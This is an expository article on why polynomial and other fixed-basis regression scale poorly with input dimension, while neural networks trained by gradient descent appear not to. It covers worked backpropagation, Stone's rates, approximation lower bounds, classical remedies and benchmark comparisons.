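# Why polynomial regression scales poorly with dimension while networks trained by gradient descent do not

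## What is compared, and why is the difference a puzzle?

Regression estimates a function from examples. Each example pairs input values with an output value, and the aim is to find a rule that predicts the output for inputs not among the examples. A model of house prices might take floor area and age as inputs and predict the price, while a model that recognises animals in photographs takes the brightness of every pixel. The number of input values is the input dimension, written d. It is 2 for the house model and about a million for a photograph of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

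Polynomial regression builds the rule from powers and products of the inputs. It works well with a few inputs and badly with many. The pixels in the photograph give about 550 billion products of two and far more products of three. Statisticians speak of a curse of dimensionality when the parameters, examples or computation that a method requires grow so fast with d, often exponentially, that the method becomes unusable. Neural networks nonetheless take such photographs as input and classify them well. Engineers fit them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small corrections with the help of an algorithm called backpropagation. Mathematicians can only partly explain why these networks seem to avoid the curse.

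### Regression with a fixed basis

Regression assumes that an unknown function f\*, the target, relates the inputs x = (x₁, x₂, …) to the output y, perhaps with some noise. A model f is a guess at f\*, and a loss function measures its error, usually as the squared error (f(x) − y)². The average loss over the n examples used for fitting is the training loss, and the average over all the inputs the model might be given is the population risk. Only the population risk measures how well the model predicts, and practitioners estimate it on examples kept out of the fitting. Least squares picks the model with the lowest training loss.

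With two inputs and terms up to degree two, the polynomial model is

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁² + w₄x₁x₂ + w₅x₂²

This function is curved in the inputs but linear in the weights w₀ to w₅. Setting the derivative of the training loss with respect to each weight to zero therefore gives six linear equations in six unknowns. In matrix form they are ΦᵀΦw = Φᵀy, where each row of Φ holds the six terms for one example. Solving them requires no search or starting point, and the solution is unique unless one of the terms is a linear combination of the others on the training data.

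The six terms form a basis, a set of functions that the model multiplies by weights and adds together. Sine waves, splines or bumps on a regular grid can replace them, and the linear equations keep the same form. Each of these sets is a fixed basis, meaning that someone chooses the functions before seeing the data and the fitting sets only their weights.

Kernel regression also uses a fixed basis, but the computer doesn't have to list the basis functions. A kernel K(x, x′) is a similarity score between two inputs, equal to the sum, over the whole basis, of each function's value at x times its value at x′. Often a short formula gives that sum. For instance, the polynomial kernel (1 + x·x′)ᵏ covers every product of up to k inputs but takes only about d multiplications to compute. The model is then a weighted sum of similarities to the n training examples, and solving n linear equations gives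 the n weights, even if the basis is infinite. A computer can therefore fit all 550 billion products of two pixels without writing them down, but the kernel doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to determine such a model.

### A network with two layers, and one step of training

A two-layer neural network is also a weighted sum of m functions, but each of them has adjustable parts:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

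Each w is now a list of d weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each term σ(w·x), called a hidden unit, acts as a basis function that varies in only one direction of the input space, and training can change that direction. The network therefore has an adaptive basis, meaning that the data determine the shape of the basis functions as well as their weights in the sum. In deeper networks, the values of one layer of hidden units are the inputs to another layer.

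Because the units are adjustable, minimising the training loss no longer reduces to solving linear equations. The lecture notes *Week 4*, on deep architectures, give this as the reason for turning to nonlinear optimisation, typically SGD. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to all the parameters, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, from the parameters. SGD does the same with a gradient estimated from a few randomly drawn examples at each step. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the output backwards and reusing each intermediate result. A single backward sweep yields every derivative and takes about as much computation as evaluating the network.

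A network with two inputs and one hidden unit is small enough to train by hand:

f(x) = a · max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are single numbers. Suppose the example has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 and target output y = 2, and training starts from w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 and a = 0.5. The weighted sum is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the hidden unit has the value 2, and the network's output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The squared error is (1 − 2)² = 1.

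The backward sweep starts at the output, where the derivative of the squared error is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2. The outer weight a multiplies the hidden value 2, so the derivative with respect to a is −2 × 2 = −4. The hidden value is multiplied by a = 0.5, so the derivative with respect to it is −2 × 0.5 = −1. The ReLU has slope 1 for positive sums, so it leaves this −1 unchanged. Each inner weight multiplies its own input, so the derivatives are −1 × 1 = −1 for w₁ and −1 × 2 = −2 for w₂. Both calculations use the same intermediate −1, and in a large network the saving comes from this sharing.

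With a learning rate of 0.05, a rises to 0.7, w₁ to 1.05 and w₂ to 0.6. The output on the same example is now 0.7 × 2.25 = 1.575, and the squared error has dropped from 1 to about 0.18. The step changed the outer weight a, as it would in any regression, but it also turned the direction in which the hidden unit varies by about three degrees towards x₂. If w₁ and w₂ had stayed frozen, the model would have been a regression on one fixed basis function, and solving 2a = 2 would have given the best a directly.

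### Functions and fitting are separate choices

Polynomials are a class of functions, while SGD is a method for choosing a function from a class, and backpropagation computes the derivatives it uses. The popular form of the puzzle, polynomial regression against SGD with backpropagation, therefore compares a class of functions with a training method. SGD can also fit a polynomial. The training loss has no local minima other than global ones, so small steps lead towards a least-squares solution that could be found directly by solving linear equations. The polynomial still has billions of product terms whichever method is used.

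What each class can represent does not fully explain the difference either. By the universal approximation theorem, a two-layer network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, but the theorem does not specify how many units are needed. E, Ma and colleagues (2020) observe in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* that polynomials can also approximate any such function, yet are of limited use in high dimension.

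It helps to consider whether the basis is fixed or adaptive separately from whether the fitting method solves for the parameters directly or uses gradient descent.

| | Direct solution | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed basis | Polynomial least squares; kernel regression | The same models fitted by SGD; networks whose hidden units barely move |
| Adaptive basis | Basis functions centred on chosen data points, then linear equations for the weights | Networks whose hidden units change during training |

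The popular comparison, between the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, changes both things at once. The remaining cells show the effect of each change alone.

A network belongs at the top right when it trains in the lazy regime, in which its internal representation hardly changes. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the algebra. If the parameters θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, the network is nearly equal to its linear approximation there:

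f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The random starting values determine the derivatives in ∇f(x; θ₀) before training begins, so these functions of x, one for each parameter, form a fixed basis. Least-squares training then amounts to kernel regression with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) concludes from an earlier theorem that, for inputs on a sphere, rotation-invariant kernels like this one need on the order of dᵏ examples to learn a polynomial of degree k. For d = 1000 and k = 3, that is on the order of a billion examples. A lazy network is therefore no better here than a polynomial kernel, even though it is trained with SGD and backpropagation.

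Networks with the same architecture can fall in different rows. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 0.1, its hidden units grow and cluster around the smaller network's three directions. When the multiplier is 30, the loss also falls, but the hidden units barely move. Theorists call the first outcome feature learning, meaning that the network's internal representation changes to fit the task.

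The methods at the bottom left let the data shape the basis without using a gradient. Radford Neal's lecture notes *Neural Networks* (2011) note that covering a high-dimensional space would seem to take a huge number of local bumps. They suggest covering only the region where the inputs lie, for example by centring the bumps on a subset of the data points. Solving linear equations then gives the weights. Such a basis adapts to the location of the inputs, but it cannot adapt to the fact that the output depends on only three of the input variables, because the bumps are placed without using the outputs.

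### Three errors and three costs

A fitted model can be wrong for three reasons, which Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, define in terms of risk. Approximation error is the gap between the lowest population risk that any function in the class attains and the lowest that any function whatever could attain. Estimation error, which they call statistical error, arises because the data are a finite sample; they measure it by the largest difference between training loss and population risk across the class. Optimisation error is the amount by which the training loss of the final model exceeds the lowest training loss in the class. On average, the excess of the model's risk over the best possible is at most

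approximation error + 2 × estimation error + optimisation error

In one dimension, a polynomial of high degree can pass exactly through equally spaced points on the curve 1/(1 + 25x²), so its training loss and optimisation error are both zero. But between the points near the ends of the interval, it swings far from the curve. E and colleagues use this classical example, known as the Runge phenomenon, to show that a perfect fit to the data does not guarantee a good fit elsewhere.

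More parameters (m) reduce approximation error, more examples (n) reduce estimation error, and more computation, chiefly more training steps (t), reduces optimisation error. The number of examples needed to reach a given error is the sample complexity. These quantities interact, because a larger class of functions usually has a higher estimation error on the same amount of data. Older theory considered only the trade-off between approximation and estimation. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added optimisation error and found that large-scale problems have a different trade-off, which also depends on how much computation the fitting algorithm needs.

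The curse can affect any of the three budgets. For polynomials and similar bases with m parameters, E and colleagues give a typical error of order m^(−α/d), where α is the number of derivatives the target has. With α = 1, an error of 0.1 takes about 10ᵈ parameters. If the class contains every function whose slope stays below a fixed bound, the estimation gap shrinks only like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples. Much less is known about computation. According to *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* (2025), theorists have rarely examined whether gradient training suffers from the curse, because a network's loss is not convex, and the question remains open apart from some negative results for shallow networks.

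A theorem that some network of modest size approximates the target bounds the number of parameters needed. It does not establish how many examples are needed to identify that network, or whether SGD would find it. Keeping these questions separate helps avoid a common mistake.

### In what sense the puzzle is open

If the target may be any smooth function, every method, including networks, needs resources that grow exponentially with d. Jiao and colleagues report that networks attain the classical rate for such targets, at which the squared error falls like n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where β measures smoothness. For β = 1 and a thousand inputs, halving the error would take more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as many examples. Networks in use improve with vastly less data, so the functions they learn must be special. It is still unknown which property makes these functions special, whether networks exploit it, and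 how SGD finds the right parameters. Some guarantees cover all three errors in one argument, but the main ones that Jiao and colleagues present apply to a purpose-built design of many small networks in parallel, trained by a modified form of gradient descent that keeps the parameters within set limits.

Simon, Kunin and their twelve co-authors wrote in April 2026 that there is "no unified scientific framework" to explain why or how deep learning works. They think it is apparent that networks can represent enough functions, but unclear how training selects a good one from so large a class and why simple gradient methods suffice. They argue that a theory is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. It draws on exactly solvable models, infinite-width limits, and empirical laws that hold across many systems. Its goal is to predict average behaviour, whereas older theory focused on worst-case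 bounds. They concede that the solvable models most like real networks, which are nonlinear in both data and parameters, each capture only part of the dynamics.

The blogger LawrenceC replied the same month in *Quick Paper Review* that the case for there being some theory is stronger than the case for its breadth or usefulness. In LawrenceC's view, the field has mostly explained known phenomena after the fact, and its one notable practical product is a set of rules for carrying settings such as the learning rate from small networks to large ones. Those rules do not address the question of dimension. Within days LawrenceC softened, crediting the work on infinite width with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, but still held that an explanation of why SGD generalises in oversized networks was far from established. A commenter on LawrenceC's essay *The paper that killed deep learning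 theory* had objected that physics before the Second World War also explained only fragments of how the sun works, and that its partial tools led to the full theory. The two camps disagree much more about the theory's future than about its present state.

There is no agreed explanation, then, but there are several candidates, and more than one of them may hold at once:

- The data may have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that far fewer than d coordinates suffice locally to describe where the inputs lie, so that there is much less space to cover.
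- Adaptive basis functions may let a network get by with few terms, because it shapes them to the target where a polynomial must carry every term in advance.
- The targets may have compositional sparsity, which is to say that they consist of parts that each take only a few inputs, and a deep network can reproduce that arrangement with few parameters.
- Gradient descent may learn features by turning the hidden units towards the few directions that matter, as when the target is a single-index model, which depends on the input through one unknown weighted sum, or a multi-index model, which depends on several.
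- Networks and their training may have an implicit bias towards simple solutions, so that among the many parameter settings that fit the data they select one that also predicts well, without any explicit penalty on complexity.

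## Why do polynomials and other fixed bases fail in high dimension?

A polynomial of degree p in d variables contains every product of the variables whose exponents add up to at most p. To count these products, picture each one as a row of p stars and d bars. The stars before the first bar give the exponent of x₁, those between the first and second bars give the exponent of x₂, and so on, while any stars after the last bar go unused. With two variables and degree three, ★★|★| is x₁²x₂ and ★||★★ is just x₁. Each arrangement gives exactly one product, so the number of terms is the number of ways to choose places for p stars among d + p positions:

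C(d + p, p) = (d + p)! / (d! · p!)

The last column below is for a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel.

| Degree p | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 5,151 | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 286 | 176,851 | 4.84 billion |
| 5 | 3,003 | 97 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| equal to d | 184,756 | 9 × 10⁵⁸ | more than 10¹⁸⁴⁷ |

At a fixed degree p, the number of terms grows roughly like dᵖ/p!, which is polynomial in d, although people often call it exponential. Doubling the number of variables gives a cubic about eight times as many terms, which is enough to make cubics impractical for images. The growth is exponential in the bottom row, where the degree rises with d and the number of terms is close to 4ᵈ/√(πd).

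The degree has to rise in this way if the polynomial must reach a fixed accuracy for every smooth function. Suppose the error must stay below 0.1 everywhere for every function on the unit cube (all inputs between 0 and 1) whose slope is at most 1. A fixed basis then needs at least 5ᵈ functions, for a reason explained below. A polynomial in 10 variables needs degree 18 to have that many terms, and one in 100 variables needs a degree of about 140.

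*The Curse of Dimensionality*, a set of lecture notes from Queen's University, traces the name for this growth to a 1956 technical report by Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming. Bellman listed the difficulties of problems with many variables and wrote in the preface: "All this may be subsumed under the heading 'the curse of dimensionality'." Dynamic programming plans a sequence of decisions by computing the value of every state the system might be in. Those values were usually stored in a table with M entries along each of N variables, or Mᴺ entries in all. With M = 100, a table for three variables was already too large for the fast memory of computers at the time.

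Polynomials were at first a remedy for this problem. In *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) proposed storing the coefficients of a polynomial instead of the table. For five variables, a table with 100 values per variable has 10¹⁰ entries, while a polynomial of degree ten has 3,003 coefficients. This saving is only useful if a polynomial of degree ten approximates the function well enough. The two methods agreed well in their numerical test, but that test had only one variable.

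### Fitting the weights

Suppose that a cubic is good enough. Fitting a cubic with m terms to n examples by least squares takes about nm² multiplications to form the matrix ΦᵀΦ and about m³/3 to solve the resulting equations. For a cubic in 100 variables, the matrix fills 250 gigabytes and solving the equations takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a large computer can manage. For the small colour image, the matrix would fill nearly 200 billion gigabytes, and a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 1,200 years to solve the equations.

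A kernel avoids this computational burden but doesn't solve the shortage of data. With fewer than 4.84 billion examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and the data alone don't determine which to choose.

Even when there are enough examples, the terms may be too similar to separate. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions x⁹ and x¹⁰ have nearly the same shape. The vectors of their values at many evenly spaced points are less than three degrees apart. A small change in the data can produce a large positive weight on one term and a large negative weight on the other. For the ten powers from 1 to x⁹, the least-squares equations can magnify a relative error by a factor of about 10¹³, and ordinary computer arithmetic carries only about 16 digits.

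Bellman and Dreyfus recommended Legendre polynomials over plain powers, partly for accuracy. These are combinations of powers that are orthogonal, meaning the product of any two different ones averages to zero over the interval. In many dimensions, products of Legendre polynomials stay orthogonal if the inputs are independent and evenly spread. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so many of the terms remain nearly collinear. Changing the basis also doesn't reduce the number of terms.

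Polynomials also behave badly near the edges of the data, as the Runge phenomenon shows in one dimension. As the number of variables grows, more of the space lies near an edge. The region within 0.05 of a face of the unit cube makes up 10% of the volume for one variable, 65% for ten and 99.997% for a hundred. The lecture notes *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification* point out that most points in high dimension have an extreme value for at least one variable, and that this often holds for real data too.

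Many new inputs also fall outside the range of the training data. Given 1,000 training examples with independent variables, the chance that a new input falls outside the observed range in at least one variable is 18% for 100 variables and 99.8% for 3,072. High powers grow quickly outside that range. Going 10% beyond its end multiplies x¹⁰ by 2.6. A penalty on large weights can limit the polynomial's swings, even at very high degree, but it can't make up for missing information about the target.

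### Running out of neighbours

Predicting the output at a point from nearby examples, instead of fitting one polynomial to the whole space, works well with one variable but not with many, because hardly any examples are nearby. Bourel (2019), in *Curse of dimensionality*, computes how large a cube must be to capture a given share of evenly spread data. In ten dimensions, a cube that holds 1% of the data covers 63% of the range of every variable, and one that holds 10% covers 80%. An average over such a cube is not usefully local. A cube covering a tenth of each range would hold one example in ten billion.

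*Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification* gives the median distance from the centre of the region to the closest example as 0.067 for 10 examples in one dimension and 0.091 for 10,000 examples in four. The closest example gets further away even though the number of examples grows tenfold with each added dimension.

A simple construction shows that no method can avoid this problem for all functions with slope at most 1. Dividing the unit cube into cells of side 1/5 gives 5ᵈ cells. Each cell can hold a tent, a function whose height at any point is the distance to the nearest wall of the cell. The tent has slope 1 and a peak height of 1/10. If there are fewer than 5ᵈ examples, at least one cell contains none. The target could have a tent pointing up or down in that cell, and the examples would be the same. The two possibilities differ by 0.2 at the peak, so any prediction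 there is wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them. For ten variables, 5ᵈ is about 10 million, and for a hundred it is about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

This argument assumes outputs without noise and considers the worst error anywhere in the cube. Charles Stone established the corresponding result for noisy data. Let s be the number of bounded derivatives of the target. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, proved that the best possible squared error at a given point falls like

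n^(−2s/(2s+d))

and Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, extended this to the average over a region. The result is a minimax rate, which means that it describes the best method on the target that is worst for it. It is also the rate that Jiao and colleagues report for networks.

The rate follows from a trade-off in the size h of the neighbourhood. A suitable local fit misses a target with s derivatives by about hˢ, which contributes a squared error of about h²ˢ. About nhᵈ examples fall in the neighbourhood, so the noise contributes a squared error of about 1/(nhᵈ). Shrinking the neighbourhood reduces the first error and increases the second. They are equal when h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), and substituting this into h²ˢ gives Stone's rate.

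To prove that no other method does better, Stone compared two targets that differ only by a bump of width h and height proportional to hˢ. About nhᵈ examples land on the bump, and each provides evidence proportional to the square of the bump's height, so the total evidence is about nh^(2s+d). At the value of h above, this total stays constant as n grows, so no test can reliably distinguish the two targets. Any estimate must therefore be off by about half the bump's height for at least one of them.

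If s = 2 and all constants are one, a squared error of 0.1 requires n = 10^((4+d)/4) examples, or about 18 for one variable, 3,200 for ten and 10²⁶ for a hundred. The true constants depend on d, the noise and the size of the derivatives, so these figures illustrate how n grows with d but are too rough for choosing a sample size.

Stone reached the optimal rate in his theorem with local polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial by least squares to the examples within a distance of about n^(−1/(2s+d)) of the point being predicted. So for the class of all functions with s derivatives, no method can improve on local polynomials by more than a constant factor.

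### A limit on the number of parameters

The curse of dimensionality applies even when data are unlimited. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, considered any model with m adjustable parameters, including models that are not linear in them. They found that the worst error over functions of d variables with s derivatives is at least of order m^(−s/d). An error of ε therefore requires at least on the order of ε^(−d/s) parameters. The bound assumes that the parameters depend continuously on the target function.

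The tents give an exact version of this bound for s = 1. Multiply each of the 5ᵈ tents by its own number between −1 and 1, with at least one of the numbers equal to 1 or −1, and add up the results. The possible lists of multipliers form the surface of a box in 5ᵈ dimensions, which is a sphere with corners. Suppose a model has fewer than 5ᵈ parameters, and they depend continuously on the function being approximated. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous map from such a sphere to a space of lower dimension than the box takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. Some function f and its negative −f therefore get the same parameters and hence the same approximation. At the peak of a tent with multiplier 1 or −1, f and −f differ by 0.2, so the approximation is wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them.

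The argument doesn't depend on the form of the model, so it covers adaptive bases as well as fixed ones, for which least squares makes the weights a continuous function of the target. DeVore and colleagues showed that splines whose breakpoints can move to suit the target attain the best possible order in one dimension.

Siegel (2024), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces*, notes that the bound is vacuous without the continuity condition. A space-filling curve, a continuous line that passes through every point of a region, can run through all the functions in the class, so a single real number, the position along the curve, identifies any of them. Nearby functions may lie at very different positions, so the choice of parameter is discontinuous. Specifying the position also takes an enormous number of digits.

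### Why the limits apply to networks

Stone's bound applies to networks because it holds for every rule that turns n examples into a prediction. Training a network by SGD is such a rule, whatever the architecture.

The parameter bound assumes that the weights depend continuously on the target. Yarotsky (2017), in *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks*, observes that this need not hold for networks, and that the best choice of weights is generally discontinuous even with one hidden layer. But training does not necessarily find the best weights. If σ is smooth, each step of gradient descent is a continuous function of the current weights and the training outputs. A fixed number of steps from a fixed starting point then gives weights that depend continuously on the target, so the bound applies. This argument does not cover the ReLU,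 because its slope jumps at zero.

Deep ReLU networks can beat the bound if someone constructs the weights by hand. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, proved that their error can fall like m^(−2/d) for functions of bounded slope, compared with m^(−1/d) under the continuity condition. The construction starts with a piecewise linear approximation on a regular grid. In each patch of the grid, the digits of a single weight encode the shape of the remaining error, and a deep part of the network decodes them. The depth has to grow almost in proportion to the number of weights. Siegel (2022), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, obtained the corresponding rate m^(−2s/d) for targets with s derivatives.

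The exponent cannot be improved any further for ReLU networks because their VC dimension is limited, as *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) also explains. The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of points that the class can separate into two groups in every possible way. Approximating all the arrangements of tents requires a VC dimension at least as large as the number of tents, and a ReLU network with m weights has a VC dimension at most of order m². The number of weights needed is therefore at least about the square root of the number of tents. In a hundred dimensions, that reduces 5¹⁰⁰ to about 5⁵⁰, or 10³⁵, which is still far too many to be practical.

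Other kinds of hidden unit permit much faster rates in theory. *Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width to Power* (2020) uses units that round down to a whole number alongside ReLUs, again with weights that depend discontinuously on the target. All these constructions need fewer weights but more digits in each weight. Siegel found that the weights in the ReLU construction need higher and higher precision as the network grows, which makes it numerically unstable. With N bits in total, the best possible error for the class is of order N^(−s/d), the same as in the bound of DeVore and colleagues.

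Each tent can point either up or down, which gives 2^(5ᵈ) different functions, any two of which differ by 0.2 somewhere. An approximation with an error below 0.1 can therefore match only one of them, and a computer needs at least 5ᵈ bits to store which one it is. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By this count, it could guarantee an error below 0.1 for at most 18 variables, whatever its architecture or training method.

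All these limits concern the worst function in a very large class. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) notes that the 1989 bound does not rule out small networks with continuously chosen weights for most functions met in practice. A method can do well in high dimension if the targets come from a much smaller class, such as one that requires more smoothness. Tanner, in *Data classes for which DNNs can overcome the curse of dimensionality*, states that the number of derivatives must grow in proportion to d unless the targets have other structure, such as being compositions of simpler functions. With 100 variables and 50 bounded derivatives, Stone's exponent is 1/2, and a squared error of 0.1 takes only 100 examples if the constants are again set to one.

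The distribution of the inputs also matters. Stone assumed that the density of the examples is bounded near the point of interest, and remarked that the limit probably does not hold if the density becomes infinite there. The density does become infinite when the data are concentrated on a thin surface inside the cube.

A fixed basis often fails even when the targets come from a small class. One example is (w·x)³, the cube of one weighted sum of the inputs. For the small colour image, 3,072 numbers describe this function completely, but multiplying it out gives every product of three pixel values, nearly 4.84 billion terms. The weights of those terms all come from the same w, but least squares treats them as independent unknowns and needs enough data to determine each one. Rotation-invariant kernels similarly need on the order of d³ examples. Choosing different basis functions in advance doesn't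 solve the problem, because w is unknown. Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that every fixed basis suffers the curse of dimensionality on a class of targets that networks can approximate with few units.

### Classical repairs

Statisticians and numerical analysts found ways to work in high dimension long before deep learning. Each method relies on an assumption that narrows the class of target functions.

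Sparse selection keeps the polynomial but assumes that only a few of its terms matter. The best-known version, the lasso, adds to the squared error a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero. If k of the m terms matter, and the terms are not too strongly correlated, the number of examples needed is on the order of k·log(m/k). For 20 relevant terms out of 4.84 billion, that is about 400 examples times a constant, which mostly solves the statistical problem, but the computer still has to search through billions of terms. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the choice of coordinates. The function x₁³ has one term, but after a rotation of the inputs it becomes (w·x)³, which can have billions of terms.

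Sparse grids, which go back to the Russian mathematician Sergey Smolyak, combine coarse and fine grids and omit the points needed only for detail that is fine in many directions at once. With 31 points along each of ten axes, a full grid has 8 × 10¹⁴ points, while the corresponding sparse grid has 13,441. The sparse grid loses little accuracy if the target's mixed derivatives, those taken with respect to many different variables together, are bounded. This smoothness requirement gets stricter with each added variable. The number of points also grows, reaching 72 million for a hundred variables at the same resolution.

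Additive models assume that each variable acts on its own:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

The functions f₁ to f_d can be any smooth curves. The backfitting algorithm estimates them one at a time. It subtracts the current estimates of all the other curves from the outputs, fits one curve to what remains, and cycles through the curves until the estimates stop changing. Every step is a regression in a single variable, so the error falls at the one-variable rate, and the number of curves grows only in proportion to d. But the model cannot represent any interaction between variables, not even the product x₁x₂.

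Projection pursuit regression removes this restriction by applying the curves to weighted sums of the inputs. Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle introduced it in 1981. The model is

f(x) = g₁(w₁·x) + g₂(w₂·x) + … + gₘ(wₘ·x)

where the data determine both the directions w and the curves g. Two terms are enough for the product that defeats an additive model, since x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². With enough terms the model can approximate any continuous function, but it escapes the curse only if a small number of directions suffice.

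The algorithm usually fits one term at a time. It starts from some direction, plots the remaining error against the weighted sum, and fits a smooth curve through the plot. It then holds the curve fixed and adjusts the direction to reduce the squared error, and alternates between these two steps until neither the curve nor the direction changes much. Then it adds the next term. Fitting each curve is a regression in one variable, which needs little data. Finding the direction is harder because it is a search in d dimensions, and no formula gives the best direction directly.

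The projection pursuit model has the form of a two-layer neural network, and the two are identical if every curve g is a multiple of the same fixed function σ. Projection pursuit learns a separate curve for each direction and usually adds the terms one by one. A network uses the same simple curve for every direction, compensates with many more units, and adjusts all the directions together by gradient descent.

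## How large is the gap on real problems?

Stone's rate and the parameter bounds describe the hardest functions in very large classes, and the functions behind real data may be much easier. In direct comparisons of polynomials, kernels and networks, the gap depends on the kind of problem. On tables with a few dozen columns, the gap is small, and which method is more accurate depends on how carefully the models are tuned. On standard image tests, the other methods make roughly 1.4 to 4 times as many errors as networks. For smooth equations in a few variables, polynomials are far more accurate than networks.

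Such a comparison isolates the effect of the basis only if the models don't differ in other ways that affect performance. One model may receive already compressed inputs, or it may have a symmetry built in. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to relearn a pattern at each position. One model may also get more computing time and more careful tuning.

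### Tables of data

Cheng, Matloff and colleagues (2018), in *Polynomial Regression as an Alternative to Neural Nets*, fitted both kinds of model to twelve prediction tasks, most of them tables with fewer than a hundred columns. They concluded that polynomials of low degree did as well as networks in every case, and sometimes much better. These are seven of their results, with the best setting they list for each kind of model:

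| Task and measure | Inputs | Polynomial | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' wages, mean error | at most 15 | $24,570 | $26,805 |
| Year of a song, mean error | 90 | 7.6 years | 7.8 years |
| Strength of concrete, correlation with the truth | 8 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Letters from measurements of their shape, accuracy | 16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| Ground cover, accuracy | 54 | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Survival with kidney cancer, accuracy | about 40 | 82.9% | 71.7% |
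| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 784 | 97.1% | 98.6% |

But most of these networks were poorly trained. On wages, song years, taxi trips and course completion, ordinary linear regression also beat every network that Cheng and colleagues list. A ReLU network can reproduce any linear function, so the functions it can represent can't be the reason it lost. Some of the networks had only five units per layer, and the default settings used dropout, which switched off 30 to 40% of the units at random during training. Yury Gorishniy and colleagues reported in 2021 that a well-tuned ordinary network correctly classified about 96% of cases in the ground cover data. In the kidney data, 83.7% of the patients were alive, so always guessing "alive" would have beaten both models.

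Data preparation also differed. For songs, ground cover and digits, the polynomials received principal components, the few weighted sums of the inputs that vary most across the data. The networks for songs and ground cover received the original columns, while Cheng and colleagues took the digit network's score from elsewhere. They compressed the polynomials' inputs because the software ran out of memory. A full quadratic in 54 variables has 1,540 terms, and storing their values for some 570,000 examples takes about 7 gigabytes. This memory limit comes more from the software than from polynomials, since a program can add up the 1,540 by 1,540 matrix ΦᵀΦ one example at a time without storing the full list.

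Higher-degree polynomials performed badly even on tabular data. When the task was to predict athletes' final ranks, scaled to between 0 and 1, the median error was 0.07 for degrees one and two, 0.30 for degree three and 87 for degree four.

Gradient-boosted trees have long been the strongest rival to networks on tabular data. A decision tree splits the examples by a series of thresholds, such as "age above 40", and predicts a constant in each final group. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, fitting each one to the error that the earlier ones leave. The data determine the splits, so the trees form an adaptive basis, but fitting them needs no backpropagation. Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared trees and networks on 45 data sets in 2022 and found that trees predicted better on tables of about 10,000 rows. When they rotated the inputs at random, so that each new column mixed all the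 old ones, the networks predicted better. Part of the trees' advantage therefore comes from splitting on one column at a time, which helps when each column is meaningful by itself.

By 2025, networks matched boosted trees when they had enough time for tuning and the predictions of several networks were combined. This result comes from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets that Nick Erickson and colleagues released that June. On small tables, networks trained beforehand on millions of artificial tables did best. The best known of these, TabPFN, predicts the missing outputs in a new table without further training. A version from November 2025 handles 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and beat tuned trees across the benchmark. Linear models finished near the bottom. The benchmark did not include polynomial regression, so nobody has a fair current measurement of how far it trails.

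### The claim that networks are polynomial regression

Cheng and colleagues explained their results by arguing that networks are in essence polynomial regression. If each hidden unit applies the nonlinear function σ(t) = t², a unit in the first layer computes the square of a weighted sum of the inputs, which is a polynomial of degree two. Each further layer squares weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, which doubles the degree. The usual choices of σ are not polynomials, but polynomials can approximate them closely on a bounded interval. Networks that use them are therefore also close to polynomials whose degree rises with each layer.

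This is correct as far as it goes. But it doesn't follow that fitting the network and fitting the polynomial are the same problem, even when the match is exact. A network with ten squared units and 3,072 inputs computes

f(x) = a₁(w₁·x)² + a₂(w₂·x)² + … + a₁₀(w₁₀·x)²

and has 30,730 weights, while quadratic regression on the same inputs has 4.7 million. As with the cube of one weighted sum, a few directions determine all the polynomial's weights, so far fewer examples can suffice if the target has this form.

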